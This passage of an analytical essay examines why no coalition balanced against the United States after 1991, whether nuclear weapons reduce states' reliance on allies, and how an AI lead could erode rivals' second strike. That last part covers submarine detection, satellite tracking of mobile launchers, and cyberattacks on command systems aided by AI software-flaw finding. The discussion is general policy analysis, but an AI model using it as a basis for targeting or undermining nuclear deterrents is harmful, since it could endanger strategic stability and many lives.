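| Who should balance | States with no secure second strike and no nuclear protector | Nobody, as long as the American lead is large | States that feel threatened by the United States |
| When balancing should increase | When a state doubts that it could retaliate | When a rival or coalition could realistically catch up | When trust in American intentions falls |
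| What should matter little | The size of the American lead in conventional forces | American conduct, short of a campaign of conquest | The size of the American lead |
| What would bring a coalition back | An American ability to disarm nuclear rivals | American decline or the rise of a near-equal | American expansion at the expense of major powers |

The last row omits American disengagement because it would end American dominance without any country having to balance against the United States. Kupchan (2002), in *Hollow Hegemony or Stable Multipolarity?*, accepted that no single country would catch up with the United States for decades. He still expected Americans to lose interest in costly foreign commitments because they faced no frightening rival.

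### Germany and Japan

If nuclear weapons alone explained the absence of a coalition, Germany and Japan, which had none, should have worried about American power more than Russia and China did. They could also afford to build up their armed forces. In 2006 the Japanese economy was more than four times the size of Russia's, and the German economy about three times. Yet Germany spent 1.4 percent of its national income on its armed forces and Japan 1 percent, compared with 2 percent in China and 4.1 percent in Russia, according to Ikenberry and colleagues. Japan also had the plutonium, rockets and engineers to build nuclear weapons, but chose not to.

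The American guarantee complicates this comparison. The United States had promised to defend Germany and Japan, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and kept tens of thousands of troops in each. The guarantee could deter Russia, China or North Korea, but not the United States itself, which controlled the weapons. Germany and Japan had to trust the United States to feel safe from it.

They also had more to lose by balancing. Germany would have risked its American protection against Russia, while Russia had no such protection to lose. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence of how a frightened great power without nuclear weapons would have behaved, and no such power existed after 1991.

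Iran is the nearest example, though it is much weaker. It had good reason to fear an American attack, and it built missiles, armed militias abroad, enriched uranium and looked for partners. Russia signed a partnership treaty with Iran in January 2025, but the treaty did not commit them to defend each other, and Russia did not fight when American bombers attacked Iranian nuclear sites that June. The nuclear explanation predicts this behaviour from a state without nuclear protection. The benign-intent explanation also predicts it, because the United States was openly hostile to Iran.

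France and Germany are a better pair to compare. Both belonged to NATO, had the same American guarantee, and opposed the invasion of Iraq, but only France had nuclear weapons. France spent more on its armed forces (2.5 percent of national income in 2006) and had stayed outside NATO's integrated military command since 1966. But neither country armed itself or sought allies against the United States, and France rejoined the command in 2009. Among American allies, owning nuclear weapons made no visible difference to balancing.

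Dependence on American protection cannot fully explain Germany's restraint either, because Germany needed that protection much less once the Soviet Union had gone. Erik Voeten of Georgetown University, in the symposium that Simms introduced, compares two German chancellors. In the early 1980s Helmut Kohl accepted new American missiles even though most Germans wanted to postpone their deployment. In 2002 Gerhard Schröder opposed the Iraq war, when there was no longer a Soviet threat to make a quarrel with Washington dangerous. Germany used its new freedom to disagree in public but kept cutting its armed forces, as one would expect of a government that thought American policy was mistaken but did not feel threatened by it.

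### Could a coalition have matched the United States?

The preponderance explanation depends on who would have joined the coalition. By Ikenberry and colleagues' figures, the American economy produced $13.2 trillion in 2006, while China, Japan, Germany, Russia, France and Britain together produced $15.5 trillion. Simms similarly argues that Europe, China and the other powers could jointly have paid for a counterweight "without difficulty".

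The combined economies of Russia and China were 27 percent the size of the American economy, or about 57 percent after adjusting for their lower prices. A coalition with enough money to match the United States would have needed several of America's own allies. The American lead was too large to overcome partly because those countries remained allied with the United States, and explaining why they did requires looking at how they saw American intentions.

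Brooks and Wohlforth have a good answer to the claim that the other major powers were together rich enough to balance the United States. A single government commands American forces, while a coalition has to agree on who pays, who leads and who fights. Any challenger would also have alarmed its neighbours, who would probably have turned to the United States for help. Like Layne, Brooks and Wohlforth distinguish stopping a rising power from bringing down a dominant one, and they know of no coalition that has done the latter.

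These obstacles would have made a large coalition slow and fragile. They explain less convincingly why Russia and China did not promise to defend each other, since that would have required neither a joint command nor a global navy.

### What happened as the lead narrowed

In 2006 Russia and China together spent 16 percent as much on their armed forces as the United States. The figure rose to 24 percent in 2009 and 55 percent in 2025. If cost was the main thing keeping them from allying, an alliance should have become much more attractive over those two decades.

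The two countries moved closer but still made no promise of mutual defence, and China did not arm fast enough to strain its economy. The nuclear explanation fits this better because it implies that the size of America's conventional lead matters little. But this is not a clean test, because China was rebuilding its nuclear forces as the lead narrowed, so the security of its arsenal changed too.

Defenders of the preponderance explanation can also say that the American lead is still large enough to deter balancing. Shifrinson (2023), in *The Long Unipolar Moment?*, quotes but disputes Brooks and Wohlforth's more recent claim that the United States remains "safely above China and far, far above every other country". Nobody has settled how small the lead would have to be before balancing became feasible, so defenders can maintain the explanation at almost any figure short of equality.

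In their reply in Simms's symposium, Brooks and Wohlforth had complained about the same fault in Layne's work. If China had raised its military spending to 15 percent of national income, they wrote, Layne would have called that evidence for balance-of-power theory, yet he treated its low spending as evidence too. They predicted that nobody would balance as long as power "remains heavily concentrated" in American hands. This is an improvement because the prediction could fail, but testing it requires a numerical threshold for "heavily".

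### What happened when trust fell

The 2003 invasion of Iraq damaged allies' trust in the United States. Just after Baghdad fell, France, Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg met to discuss closer defence cooperation. Critics mocked the meeting as the "chocolate summit", and little came of it. Lieber and Alexander looked at military spending and alliances over the following two years and found no balancing.

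This episode is a weak test of the benign-intent explanation. French and German leaders had lost confidence in American judgement, but they had no reason to think that the United States might attack them next. Their behaviour is consistent with the explanation, but little they might have done would have refuted it.

Russia after 2014 is a harder test. The United States and Europe imposed sanctions over Crimea, and that December Russia's military doctrine listed NATO's growing strength and its approach to Russia's borders first among external military dangers. If trust had kept Russia from balancing against the United States, Russia should then have begun to balance in earnest.

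Russia balanced against the United States only to a limited extent. It signed a thirty-year gas contract with China in 2014 and soon sold it advanced fighters and air defence missiles. But it did not ask China for a defence pact, and in 2017 its military spending fell for the first time since 1998. Low oil prices were one reason for the cut, but a government that feared for its survival would probably have cut other spending first.

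China had no comparable quarrel with the United States in 2014, which may be why it did not join Russia then. By the early 2020s it did have one, over trade, technology and Taiwan. Both governments now distrusted the United States, and the American lead over the two was smaller than at any time since the 1990s. Under both rival explanations, balancing should therefore have increased. Xi and Putin announced a friendship with "no limits" in February 2022, but China sent no troops to help Russia in Ukraine.

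Chinese and Russian nuclear weapons were one of the few conditions favouring restraint that had not weakened, so these years are the best evidence for the nuclear explanation. The evidence is not conclusive, because China and Russia also distrusted each other, and each could regard American policy as hostile without expecting an invasion.

Trust among American allies fell again in January 2025, when President Trump refused to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, a NATO member without nuclear weapons. Friedrich Merz, who became German chancellor that May, said he wanted to discuss nuclear protection with France and Britain. His main worry was that the United States might no longer defend Europe against Russia, which suggests that an ally can lose trust in the United States and still fear another country more.

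### Sea powers before nuclear weapons

The evidence so far comes from a period when nuclear weapons, American strength and American restraint were all present to some degree. Earlier centuries allow a comparison without nuclear weapons. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) examined great-power alliances over the last five hundred years and distinguished leading states with the strongest army in Europe, such as France under Napoleon, from those with the strongest navy, such as Britain.

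Coalitions often formed against the leading land power in Europe, but much less often against the leading sea power. Contrary to the usual theory, as naval power became more concentrated in one state, coalitions against that state became rarer and smaller. Other great powers were more likely to ally with the leading sea power than against it, and the alliances with it were larger.

*Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010), a blog post on the article, reproduces Levy and Thompson's reasoning. States care most about their territory and political independence, and it takes a large army to threaten either one. A navy can control trade routes and impose bad terms on other countries, which they may resent, but it cannot seize their capitals. In 1915 the British writer Norman Angell used a similar argument to explain why the world feared German militarism but not British sea power.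 A leading sea power can also be useful to other states, since it may help them against a dangerous neighbour, offer access to its markets or share the spoils of a war it seems likely to win.

In 1672 England and France together attacked the Dutch Republic, the leading sea power of the mid-seventeenth century. England was a rival sea power, and Levy and Thompson argue that such states threaten one another more than they threaten land powers. But within two years Spain and the Holy Roman Emperor were fighting beside the Dutch, because they considered the French army the greater danger.

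One exception is the American War of Independence, when Britain had the strongest navy in the world and France, Spain and the Dutch all fought it. But Britain faced no such coalition in the nineteenth century, when it was even stronger.

This record is the most serious problem for the nuclear explanation. If great powers seldom combined against a dominant sea power before 1945, a coalition against the United States after 1991 would have been unlikely even without nuclear weapons. The United States lies across an ocean from Russia's main cities and from China, and it has not tried to annex either country's territory.

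The comparison with Britain has limits, though. Brooks and Wohlforth note that leading states before the United States had either naval and commercial dominance or the strongest army, but not both. At the height of British power, France and Russia each had more soldiers than Britain and spent more on their armed forces. The United States can send both a fleet and an army across the ocean, as it did against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, and it keeps forces in Germany, Japan and South Korea. A country that fears American bombing or an American landing has more reason to worry than nineteenth-century Russia had about the Royal Navy.

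America's distance did not reassure the Soviet Union either. Between 1945 and 1949, before it had a nuclear weapon, the Soviet Union armed as hard as it could against the United States. In the 1990s, Russia had thousands of warheads and let its army decay, though the United States was just as far away. The arsenal is a large difference between the two periods, but Russia in the 1990s was also much poorer and on far better terms with Washington.

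Five centuries of data also contain fewer separate cases than they seem to. The main leaders at sea after 1600 were the Dutch, the British and the Americans, and the scarcity of alliances against Britain in one decade is not independent of their scarcity in the next.

Distance probably explains much of why China did not expect an invasion, since the United States would have had to land an army in a country of more than a billion people. It is a weaker explanation for Russia after 2004, when NATO members lay along its western border.

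### Brooks and Wohlforth's response

Brooks and Wohlforth come closest to answering the nuclear argument in their symposium reply to the political scientist Charles Glaser. They object that his case holds only if states balance solely to protect their survival. They argue that states also balance for status and "secondary security", and their book describes earlier rivalries in which such motives led states to challenge the leading power. Russia and China had these motives after 1991. Brooks and Wohlforth conclude that if the two countries still did not balance, it was because they lacked the means.

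This is a fair objection to any theory in which a secure state has no further goals, and Glenn made much the same point against Craig. But it does not show that nuclear weapons were unimportant. States have often fought against terrible odds when their survival was at stake, so a heavy burden alone would not have stopped Russia from balancing if it had expected conquest. Since Russia did not balance, something must have kept it from expecting conquest.

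Brooks and Wohlforth supply part of the answer themselves. They accept that other powers might bear the enormous cost of balancing if the United States began a campaign of global conquest. They then dismiss the possibility, partly because large-scale conquest makes little sense "in an age of nuclear weapons". Their argument thus relies on nuclear weapons to explain why the United States was not a mortal threat, and on American strength to explain why others did not challenge it over lesser matters. (They also quote Craig with approval on the failure of balance-of-power predictions, but do not take up the role Craig gives to nuclear weapons.)

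The two explanations also overlap because nuclear weapons are a kind of power. A version of Shifrinson's article on the Cato Institute website lists nuclear weapons and favourable geography among the most important factors in judging which states are great powers. Ikenberry and colleagues likewise say that others can contest American forces near their own territory, especially where nuclear deterrence is credible. If so, military spending figures exaggerate the American lead over Russia and China in the one kind of war that could have ended their independence.

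### More than one sufficient cause

The absence of a coalition against the United States may be overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes and any one of them would have been enough. Russia and China might have stayed apart because they had nuclear weapons, but they might also have stayed apart without those weapons, because the United States was too strong, too far away or not frightening enough.

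The absence of a coalition is nearly useless for choosing between the three explanations, because each of them alone would make it likely. Suppose someone begins by thinking the three equally likely. The nuclear and preponderance explanations each imply a 95 percent chance that no coalition will form, and the benign-intent explanation implies a 90 percent chance. After seeing no coalition, that person should rate the three at 34, 34 and 32 percent, barely different from the initial 33 percent each.

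Russia's behaviour after 2014 is more informative because the explanations lead to different predictions about it. Suppose the chance of Russia and China not forming a defence pact was 90 percent if either the nuclear explanation or the American-strength explanation was correct, but only 40 percent under the benign-intent explanation, because trust had collapsed. Starting again from equal odds, the absence of a pact would leave the three explanations at about 41, 41 and 18 percent respectively. These numbers are invented, and more than one explanation can be true, but the example shows why the cases in which conditions changed deserve the most attention.

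Few such cases exist because the United States is the only unipole of the nuclear age. Most conditions carried over from one year to the next, so the thirty-five years without a coalition can't be counted as thirty-five separate tests. Studies of many countries' alliances can add cases, but none of those countries faced a unipole other than the United States.

### How much weight the nuclear explanation keeps

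Nuclear weapons explain very little about why Britain and France did not balance against the United States. Both were American allies, and Germany, which had no nuclear weapons, did not balance either. The explanation applies only indirectly to Germany and Japan. American nuclear weapons helped protect them from their neighbours, which reduced their need for large forces of their own, but they trusted the United States not to turn on them.

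China is an intermediate case. In the 1990s and 2000s it was far from the United States, much poorer and increasingly dependent on American trade, and it was slow to protect its few long-range missiles. Those conditions could have kept China from seeking a coalition even if it had no nuclear weapons. The nuclear explanation has become more important since then, as China has grown richer and more suspicious of American aims without looking for an ally to guarantee its survival.

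The nuclear explanation is strongest for Russia, especially since 2014. Russia has a long border with NATO, a much smaller economy than the United States and leaders who say openly that they distrust American intentions. Russia's weakness helps explain why it did not compete with the United States around the world, but its nuclear arsenal, not its weakness, explains why it felt safe enough to send much of its army into Ukraine and leave the Finnish border thinly defended.

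## Whether nuclear-armed states rely less on allies

If nuclear weapons explain why Russia and China never allied against the United States, they should make other states less dependent on allies too. *Just Like Yesterday* lists this among the standard predictions of nuclear-revolution theory, the school of thought that grew out of mutual assured destruction. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, so one can compare how each behaved before and after getting them. The theory implies three changes:

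- States should form fewer new alliances. A researcher could count the defence pacts each state signed in the twenty years before and after, and compare the change with that in similar states without nuclear weapons.
- States should leave the alliances they already have. Governments seldom renounce a treaty, so weaker signs count too, such as pulling forces out of a joint command or defying an ally.
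- States should spend less on conventional forces. One can measure this in soldiers, weapons or money, and the answer may depend on whether one compares spending with national income or with a rival's budget.

The relevant alliances here are those that protect the nuclear state. Rapp-Hooper (2015), in *Absolute Alliances*, notes that the stronger state supplies the military help in nuclear guarantees, such as the American promise to Japan.

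### The nine nuclear-armed states

Scholars often study alliances using the Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions (ATOP) dataset, which sorts treaties by what the members promise. A defence pact commits a state to help an ally if it is attacked, while a consultation pact requires only talks. DiGiuseppe and Poast (2016), in *Arms versus Democratic Allies*, report that 217 of ATOP's 648 agreements are purely consultative and 92 are purely defensive.

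The table applies this distinction to the nine states' main treaties, some of which are too recent to be in the dataset. The first column gives the dates when the states first had usable weapons, which for Britain and France was three or four years after their first tests. Pacts listed without an end date in the last column are still in force.

| State (usable weapons from) | Defence pacts at that time | Main defence pacts made since |
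|---|---|---|
| United States (1945) | Wartime allies; most of Latin America | Most of Latin America (1947); NATO (1949); Australia and the Philippines (1951); South Korea (1953); Thailand (1954); Taiwan (1954–80); Japan (1960) |
| Soviet Union, later Russia (1949) | Britain, France and most of communist Eastern Europe | China (1950–80); Warsaw Pact (1955–91); North Korea (1961–96 and 2024); several former Soviet republics (from 1992) |
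| Britain (1955) | NATO; the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO); the Baghdad Pact in the Middle East | Malaya (1957–71); Germany (2025) |
| France (1964) | NATO; SEATO; several former African colonies | Other European Union members (2009); Greece (2021); Poland (2025) |
| China (1964) | Soviet Union (until 1980); North Korea | None |
| Israel (1967) | None | None |
| India (late 1980s) | None | None |
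| Pakistan (late 1980s) | None still operating | Saudi Arabia (2025) |
| North Korea (first test in 2006) | China | Russia (2024) |

Six of the nine nuclear-armed states signed new defence pacts after they had nuclear weapons, which seems to refute the idea that the weapons replace allies. It is also hard to find a state that gave up a protector after building the bomb. China's alliance with the Soviet Union had broken down before China's first nuclear test, although the treaty formally remained in force until 1980.

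The result changes if one counts only promises of protection from a much stronger state. The United States and the Soviet Union had no stronger state to turn to. Of the other seven nuclear-armed states, five had obtained such a promise before they had nuclear weapons: Britain, France, China, Pakistan and North Korea. Only North Korea has obtained a new one since acquiring nuclear weapons.

The nuclear explanation predicts this, but there are other reasons for it. Britain and France were already in NATO and hardly needed another protector. Most of the earlier pacts were signed between 1949 and 1961, when many states without nuclear weapons were also signing pacts. All sixteen countries that have joined NATO since 1999 lacked nuclear weapons, but so did almost every country that might have joined.

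North Korea is the clearest exception, because it had already tested six nuclear devices when it signed the 2024 treaty with Russia. But it was also supplying Russia's war in Ukraine, and it wanted money, oil and military technology in return. The treaty may therefore have had more to do with trade than with fear of conquest.

### India, Pakistan and Israel compared with Britain and France

Until 2025, India, Pakistan and Israel had nuclear weapons but no working defence pact. None of them had a dependable protector when it built its weapons, so the weapons replaced little allied protection, although the lack of pacts makes it look as if these states had swapped allies for a bomb.

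India lost a border war to China in 1962, and its 1971 treaty with the Soviet Union did not commit the Soviets to defend it. Pakistan had joined SEATO and the Baghdad Pact, but its allies did not fight for it in 1971, when India defeated it and East Pakistan became Bangladesh. Pakistan's leaders decided soon afterwards to get nuclear weapons. Israel wanted an American guarantee, but the United States decided against giving one. Rapp-Hooper argues that such guarantees form only when the two states have the same enemies. Israel's enemies included Arab states with which the United States wanted good relations.

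Israel's lack of a treaty therefore reflects American reluctance more than Israel's needs. Israel has also continued to depend on American help. After Egypt and Syria attacked by surprise in the 1973 war, Israel ran checks on its nuclear-capable missiles that American intelligence could observe. The political scientist Mark Bell thinks these checks helped persuade the United States to send Israel conventional weapons. If so, Israel used its nuclear arsenal to get more help from its main supporter.

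Britain and France built nuclear weapons while already under American protection, and they kept both the weapons and the alliance. They doubted the American promise to defend them, so they held their own arsenals as insurance. In all five cases, a state's alliances before it had the bomb are a good guide to its alliances afterwards. The bomb seems to have made little difference to formal alliance membership, though it could still have changed how closely a state followed its ally.

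### More independence within an alliance

Bell examined this possibility in *Nuclear Reactions* (2021), which *Just Like Yesterday* reviews. In his theory of "nuclear opportunism", governments use nuclear weapons for whatever aims they already have. He expects a state under serious threat at home to stand firmer or become more aggressive towards its enemy, and a safer state with a powerful ally to become more independent, which he defines as doing things the ally opposes or does not support.

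The British chapter, *Independence and Status*, starts in 1955, when Britain's new Valiant bombers could first carry atomic bombs to the Soviet Union. British leaders had wanted such a force partly because they did not trust the United States to stay in Europe or to bomb the targets that most threatened Britain. In 1946 the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told colleagues that Britain needed the bomb so that no later foreign secretary would be talked down to by an American secretary of state.

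Britain also wanted to save money, and its conventional forces shrank quickly. It had between 800,000 and 850,000 people in uniform from 1951 to 1954, and 520,000 by 1960. The end of the Korean War and a weak economy would have led to some cuts anyway. Bell's best evidence that nuclear weapons contributed is that the cuts began only when the bombers were ready, even though a 1952 strategy paper had already recommended relying on nuclear weapons instead of troops. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan also told Parliament that ending conscription depended on accepting nuclear weapons.

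Britain kept its commitments to NATO, SEATO and the Baghdad Pact, and offered its allies nuclear protection in place of troops it could no longer afford. The British case therefore supports the prediction about conventional forces but contradicts the one about leaving alliances.

Britain's experience offers more limited support for the idea that nuclear weapons make a state less reliant on its allies. In 1956 Britain joined France and Israel in attacking Egypt over the Suez Canal, against American wishes. The United States then refused to support the pound, and Britain had to stop. British leaders had also hoped that having their own bomb would persuade the United States to share nuclear technology. In 1962 Britain agreed to buy American Polaris missiles for its submarines, which made its deterrent more dependent on the United States.

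France had nuclear bombers by the end of 1964 and left NATO's joint command in 1966. Charles de Gaulle had said that a country without nuclear weapons could not control its own destiny, and Bell sees the withdrawal as a result of France's nuclear weapons. But de Gaulle had taken France's Mediterranean fleet out of NATO's wartime command in 1959, before France had tested a bomb. He probably wanted both the bomb and the withdrawal for the same reason, although the bomb made withdrawal safer. France stayed in the alliance itself, so it still had an American promise of defence.

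Bell's theory fits some of the other states less well. He expected China, a rising power without a protector, to use nuclear weapons to extend its influence. China's leaders instead used them for little beyond resisting nuclear threats, which is closer to what nuclear-revolution theory predicts. The United States relied more on alliances, not less. After the Second World War, it used nuclear weapons to promise protection to far more countries than it could have defended cheaply with troops.

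### Pakistan's conventional arms

Pakistan is a good place to look for savings on conventional forces because it is poor, its main enemy is much larger, and its nuclear weapons are meant to deter that enemy. In 2015 Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who had run the nuclear programme for 15 years, told an American audience that nuclear weapons had made conventional war in South Asia "near redundant". He said India and Pakistan could therefore spend more on their people, according to *Guns and Butter in Pakistan* (Butt, 2015).

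Ahsan Butt found that Pakistan kept up its conventional competition with India after acquiring nuclear weapons. In *Do Nuclear Weapons Affect the Guns-butter Trade-off*, he argues that it did so mainly because it still wanted to change the status quo in Kashmir.

Butt expects a state to replace conventional forces with nuclear ones only if it accepts the existing borders and nuclear deterrence alone can deal with the threats it faces. He also reviewed Britain, China, France, India, Israel, the Soviet Union and the United States, and concluded that states rarely meet these conditions and never do so for long. China does not meet the first because it claims Taiwan. Britain came close to meeting both in the late 1950s, but in 1982 it needed a fleet and thousands of troops to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina, which had invaded despite Britain's nuclear weapons.

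India did not save money either. Defence rose from 16.9 percent of government spending in 1987–88 to 19 percent in 1990–91, when India had just acquired usable nuclear weapons and was in a financial crisis. Bell doubts that the weapons caused the rise, because the Soviet Union was collapsing at the same time.

One can also read Pakistan's budget differently. *A Pakistani's Response to a Normal Nuclear Pakistan*, an article on the regional website South Asian Voices, puts defence at about 2.6 percent of national income, the lowest share since independence. Pakistan's declared budget at the time was $7.6 billion, against India's $40 billion. By 2023 India was spending nearly ten times as much as Pakistan, according to the Stimson Center's *25 Years After Kargil*. These figures come from different sources, and Pakistan's official budget leaves out military pensions, but Pakistan has clearly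 not matched India's spending.

This does not refute Butt, whose argument is about the forces Pakistan keeps and what it wants them to do. A country with a much smaller economy can fall behind in an arms race while still competing in it. But Pakistan might have spent an even larger share of its income without nuclear weapons, and Butt's evidence cannot rule this out.

In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-held Kashmir. India responded in May with strikes on Pakistan, and Pakistan again used its conventional forces. Akhtar (2026), in *Stability Under Pressure*, notes that nuclear weapons did not stop India from attacking and that Pakistan retaliated to restore its credibility. Four months later, Pakistan signed its defence pact with Saudi Arabia. Some commentators suggested that the pact put Saudi Arabia under Pakistani nuclear protection. Akhtar considers this alarmist because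 Pakistan built its arsenal to offset India's strength.

### What statistical studies have tested

No statistical study seems to test directly whether acquiring nuclear weapons changes how many allies a state has. The closest research is on whether states with allies spend less on their own forces, and whether protection by a nuclear power makes a state less likely to build a bomb.

Kimball (2009), in *Explaining the Relationship between Foreign Policy Substitution & the Distributional Dilemma*, explains why an alliance might save money. Suppose voters want more welfare spending that would require cutting defence by $10 billion. If an alliance can provide the same security for $4 billion, the government can meet the demand and still have $6 billion left. Kimball modelled alliance formation and military spending together for all countries after 1950, because each decision affects the other.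 The results supported the idea that governments turn to alliances when their citizens want more social spending.

Other studies disagree about whether allies and arms are substitutes. DiGiuseppe and Poast suspected that the answer depends on how much a state can trust its ally. In yearly data from 1950 to 2001 for all countries with available figures, they found that states with a democratic ally spent less on their militaries than others, while those with only undemocratic allies did not. The result held when they allowed for the possibility that states with smaller defence needs find it easier to get democratic allies.

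DiGiuseppe and Shea (2021), in *Alliances, signals of support, and military effort*, asked the same question about American allies between 1960 and 2010. An alliance with the United States by itself made almost no difference to a country's military spending. Countries spent less when the United States also showed its support, for example by stationing troops or sending its leaders to visit. Their rivals spent less too, perhaps because they saw less chance of a successful attack.

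Nuclear guarantees follow a similar pattern. In *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work*, Narang (2014) examined defence pacts between nuclear and non-nuclear states from 1950 to 2001. The protected state tended to spend less on defence, and was less likely to seek its own bomb, if the treaty specified exactly when the guarantee applied and set up joint military institutions. Narang contrasts Britain and France with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on American protection. But South Korea and Taiwan both had secret nuclear weapons programmes during the Cold War, which the United States stopped through pressure as well as protection.

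Earlier studies of nuclear guarantees had conflicting results. In Narang's summary, two found that a guarantee made a state less likely to acquire nuclear weapons but had no clear effect on whether it tried to. Two others found that states with guarantees were more likely to start a programme or acquire a weapon. A later study by Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found that guarantees reduced interest in the bomb at every stage.

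Research on allies supports the claim that states with protection they trust feel less need to arm themselves. It cannot show how much military spending a nuclear arsenal would save. Nuclear weapons might save a government more than a reliable ally does, because the government controls them itself, but they are of little use in a border clash or in retaking an island, where an ally's soldiers can help.

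### Why nuclear status is hard to test

Nine states are too few for most statistical methods. If nuclear weapons had no effect, and each state was equally likely to end up with more allies or fewer, seven or more of the nine would still end up with fewer about 9 percent of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5 percent, so at least eight states would need to have fewer allies. If the weapons gave each state a 70 percent chance of having fewer allies, eight or more states would have fewer only about 20 percent of the time.

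States without allies are also more likely to build nuclear weapons. In a hypothetical set of twenty countries, ten have a dependable ally. One of those ten and five of the others acquire nuclear weapons, and no country's alliances change. Five of the six nuclear states, or 83 percent, now lack a dependable ally, compared with five of the other fourteen, or 36 percent. A researcher who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that nuclear weapons replace allies.

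Comparing each state with its own past avoids this mistake, but other things change over time too. Better information about why states wanted the bomb would help. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix* (Monteiro and Debs 2014) lists, for each state that considered building one, which countries it saw as threats and which side any nuclear power was likely to take. A study of alliances could use these data to compare states that faced similar dangers and had similar support.

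States also keep alliances for reasons other than survival. China still has its 1961 treaty with North Korea, which gives it some influence over a difficult neighbour but adds little to its own defence. NATO membership gives Britain and France a say in European security. If these states no longer needed their treaties to survive but kept them anyway, a count of treaties would not show that they relied less on allies.

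Counting treaties can also make nuclear states look more self-reliant than they are. After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, China moved closer to the United States without signing a defence pact. China had tested its first bomb in 1964, but its arsenal was still small and vulnerable, so it had good reason to want help. Pakistan has no defence pact with China but bought 81 percent of its imported arms there between 2020 and 2024, according to SIPRI. Both states faced a stronger enemy and wanted outside support but did without a formal promise of defence, as Russia and China have done in their own cooperation.

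## How AI superiority could threaten a second strike

A nuclear arsenal can replace allies only while some of it would survive an attack. A country with a large enough lead in artificial intelligence might be able to take that protection away from its rivals. The United States is the most likely to gain such a lead, though China could too.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined this possibility in a 2025 article for Foreign Affairs and then in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They describe three ways an attacker could escape retaliation. It could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons before launch, disable the command system that would order retaliation, or intercept the missiles the rival fires back. It could also combine these, using missile defences to stop whatever its first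 strike missed.

### Better analysis and faster research

AI could help an attacker analyse information it already collects. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. Software that recognises patterns could search them much faster. This would require no new satellites, so the improvement could come suddenly and a rival might not notice it.

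AI could also speed up military research and produce new or much cheaper weapons and sensors. A country would still have to test these and build them in large numbers, which takes time and is hard to hide. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the most detailed case that this kind of progress could defeat a nuclear deterrent.

Studies of existing sensors can show roughly how much an attacker would gain from better analysis, but they are much weaker evidence about what a country might build after several years of research by advanced AI.

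### Submarines

AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and radar satellites, and by filtering out ocean noise. It could also guide large numbers of underwater drones.

The main obstacle to finding submarines is that seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals. Navies therefore rely mainly on sound, which the ocean distorts. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided underwater. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming is also shortening the distance at which sound reveals a submarine in most of the areas it studied.

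Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Using AI to process passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, was the only combination that offered a real improvement. Sanchez calls the gain evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains that better software cannot fully make up for quieter submarines, because setting sonar to react to fainter sounds also produces more false alarms. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect and stay closer to home, where ships, aircraft and mines can protect them. Sensors are easier to install and maintain in home waters than across a distant ocean, so Stefanick expects new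 technology to help the defender more. He thinks missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least 20 years.

Others expect submarines to lose their advantage. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* argues that cheap underwater drones will improve faster than crewed submarines. Asia Times reports a forecast that the oceans could become transparent to sensors in the mid-2030s. It also cites Chinese articles claiming that a detection system could cut submarines' chance of survival to 5 percent. Two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute in London replied that such a system would need several layers of connected sensors, and probably extensive data on the sounds of particular submarines.

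The forecasts of transparent oceans depend on an attacker building enormous numbers of sensors and drones and keeping them working in waters that the rival defends. Better analysis alone would not be enough. The attacker would also have to find every submarine on patrol. Winter-Levy says that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, and even a Chinese submarine, which carries 12 missiles, could destroy several cities.

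### Mobile launchers

AI is probably more useful against missiles on trucks. China shows its launchers in public parades, so software could learn to recognise them from the many pictures available. An attacker that does not know exactly where a truck is has to spread its warheads over a wide area. Better analysis could shrink that area, so the attacker would need fewer warheads.

Cheaper satellites help as well. A French satellite of the late 1980s cost $200 million and showed details about 10 metres across, while a current commercial one costs under $5 million and shows details half a metre across (Fetter and Sankaran 2024, *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*). A group of 21 of these newer satellites can photograph a given place six times a day, and the operator plans to raise that to 30 times a day.

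With six satellite pictures a day, the average gap between pictures is four hours, and a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 160 kilometres in that time. With 30 pictures a day, the gap is 48 minutes and the distance is 32 kilometres, which makes the area to search about 25 times smaller. Optical satellites need daylight and clear skies, but radar satellites can take images at night and through cloud. The United States and China are investing heavily in military satellites.

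The country that owns the trucks can respond cheaply. Lalwani mentions putting nets over roads, using decoy vehicles and moving at night. MacDonald, in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, concludes that simple changes in how a country operates its launchers can protect them today, and that technical countermeasures could do so into the near future. *Hide and Seek*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, likewise found that cheap countermeasures work against radar satellites. These conclusions are persuasive for current technology and modest improvements to it, but they do not cover a rival whose sensors are several generations ahead.

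### Silos

AI adds little to an attack on silos, since attackers already know where they are and American missiles can already destroy most of them. A silo's main protection now is the chance to fire its missile before the attacking warheads land. Pimpale notes that silos react fastest of all nuclear forces and have the communications hardest to disrupt.

An attacker would try to shorten the warning or make it less convincing, and AI-assisted research might help with both. However, missiles take several minutes to arrive even from nearby, and a government ready to launch on warning might need only those minutes.

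### Disabling the command system

According to Lalwani, the American system for detecting an attack and ordering retaliation has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, command aircraft and bunkers.

AI might help an attacker track mobile command posts, but Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible danger and also the hardest to assess. Hays (2026) explains in *On the Precipice* that the United States is replacing analogue equipment with digital systems, which are faster but have new weaknesses. Pimpale doubts that anyone could hack a warning system outright, but thinks an attacker could confuse or delay one. He points to the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find flaws in software.

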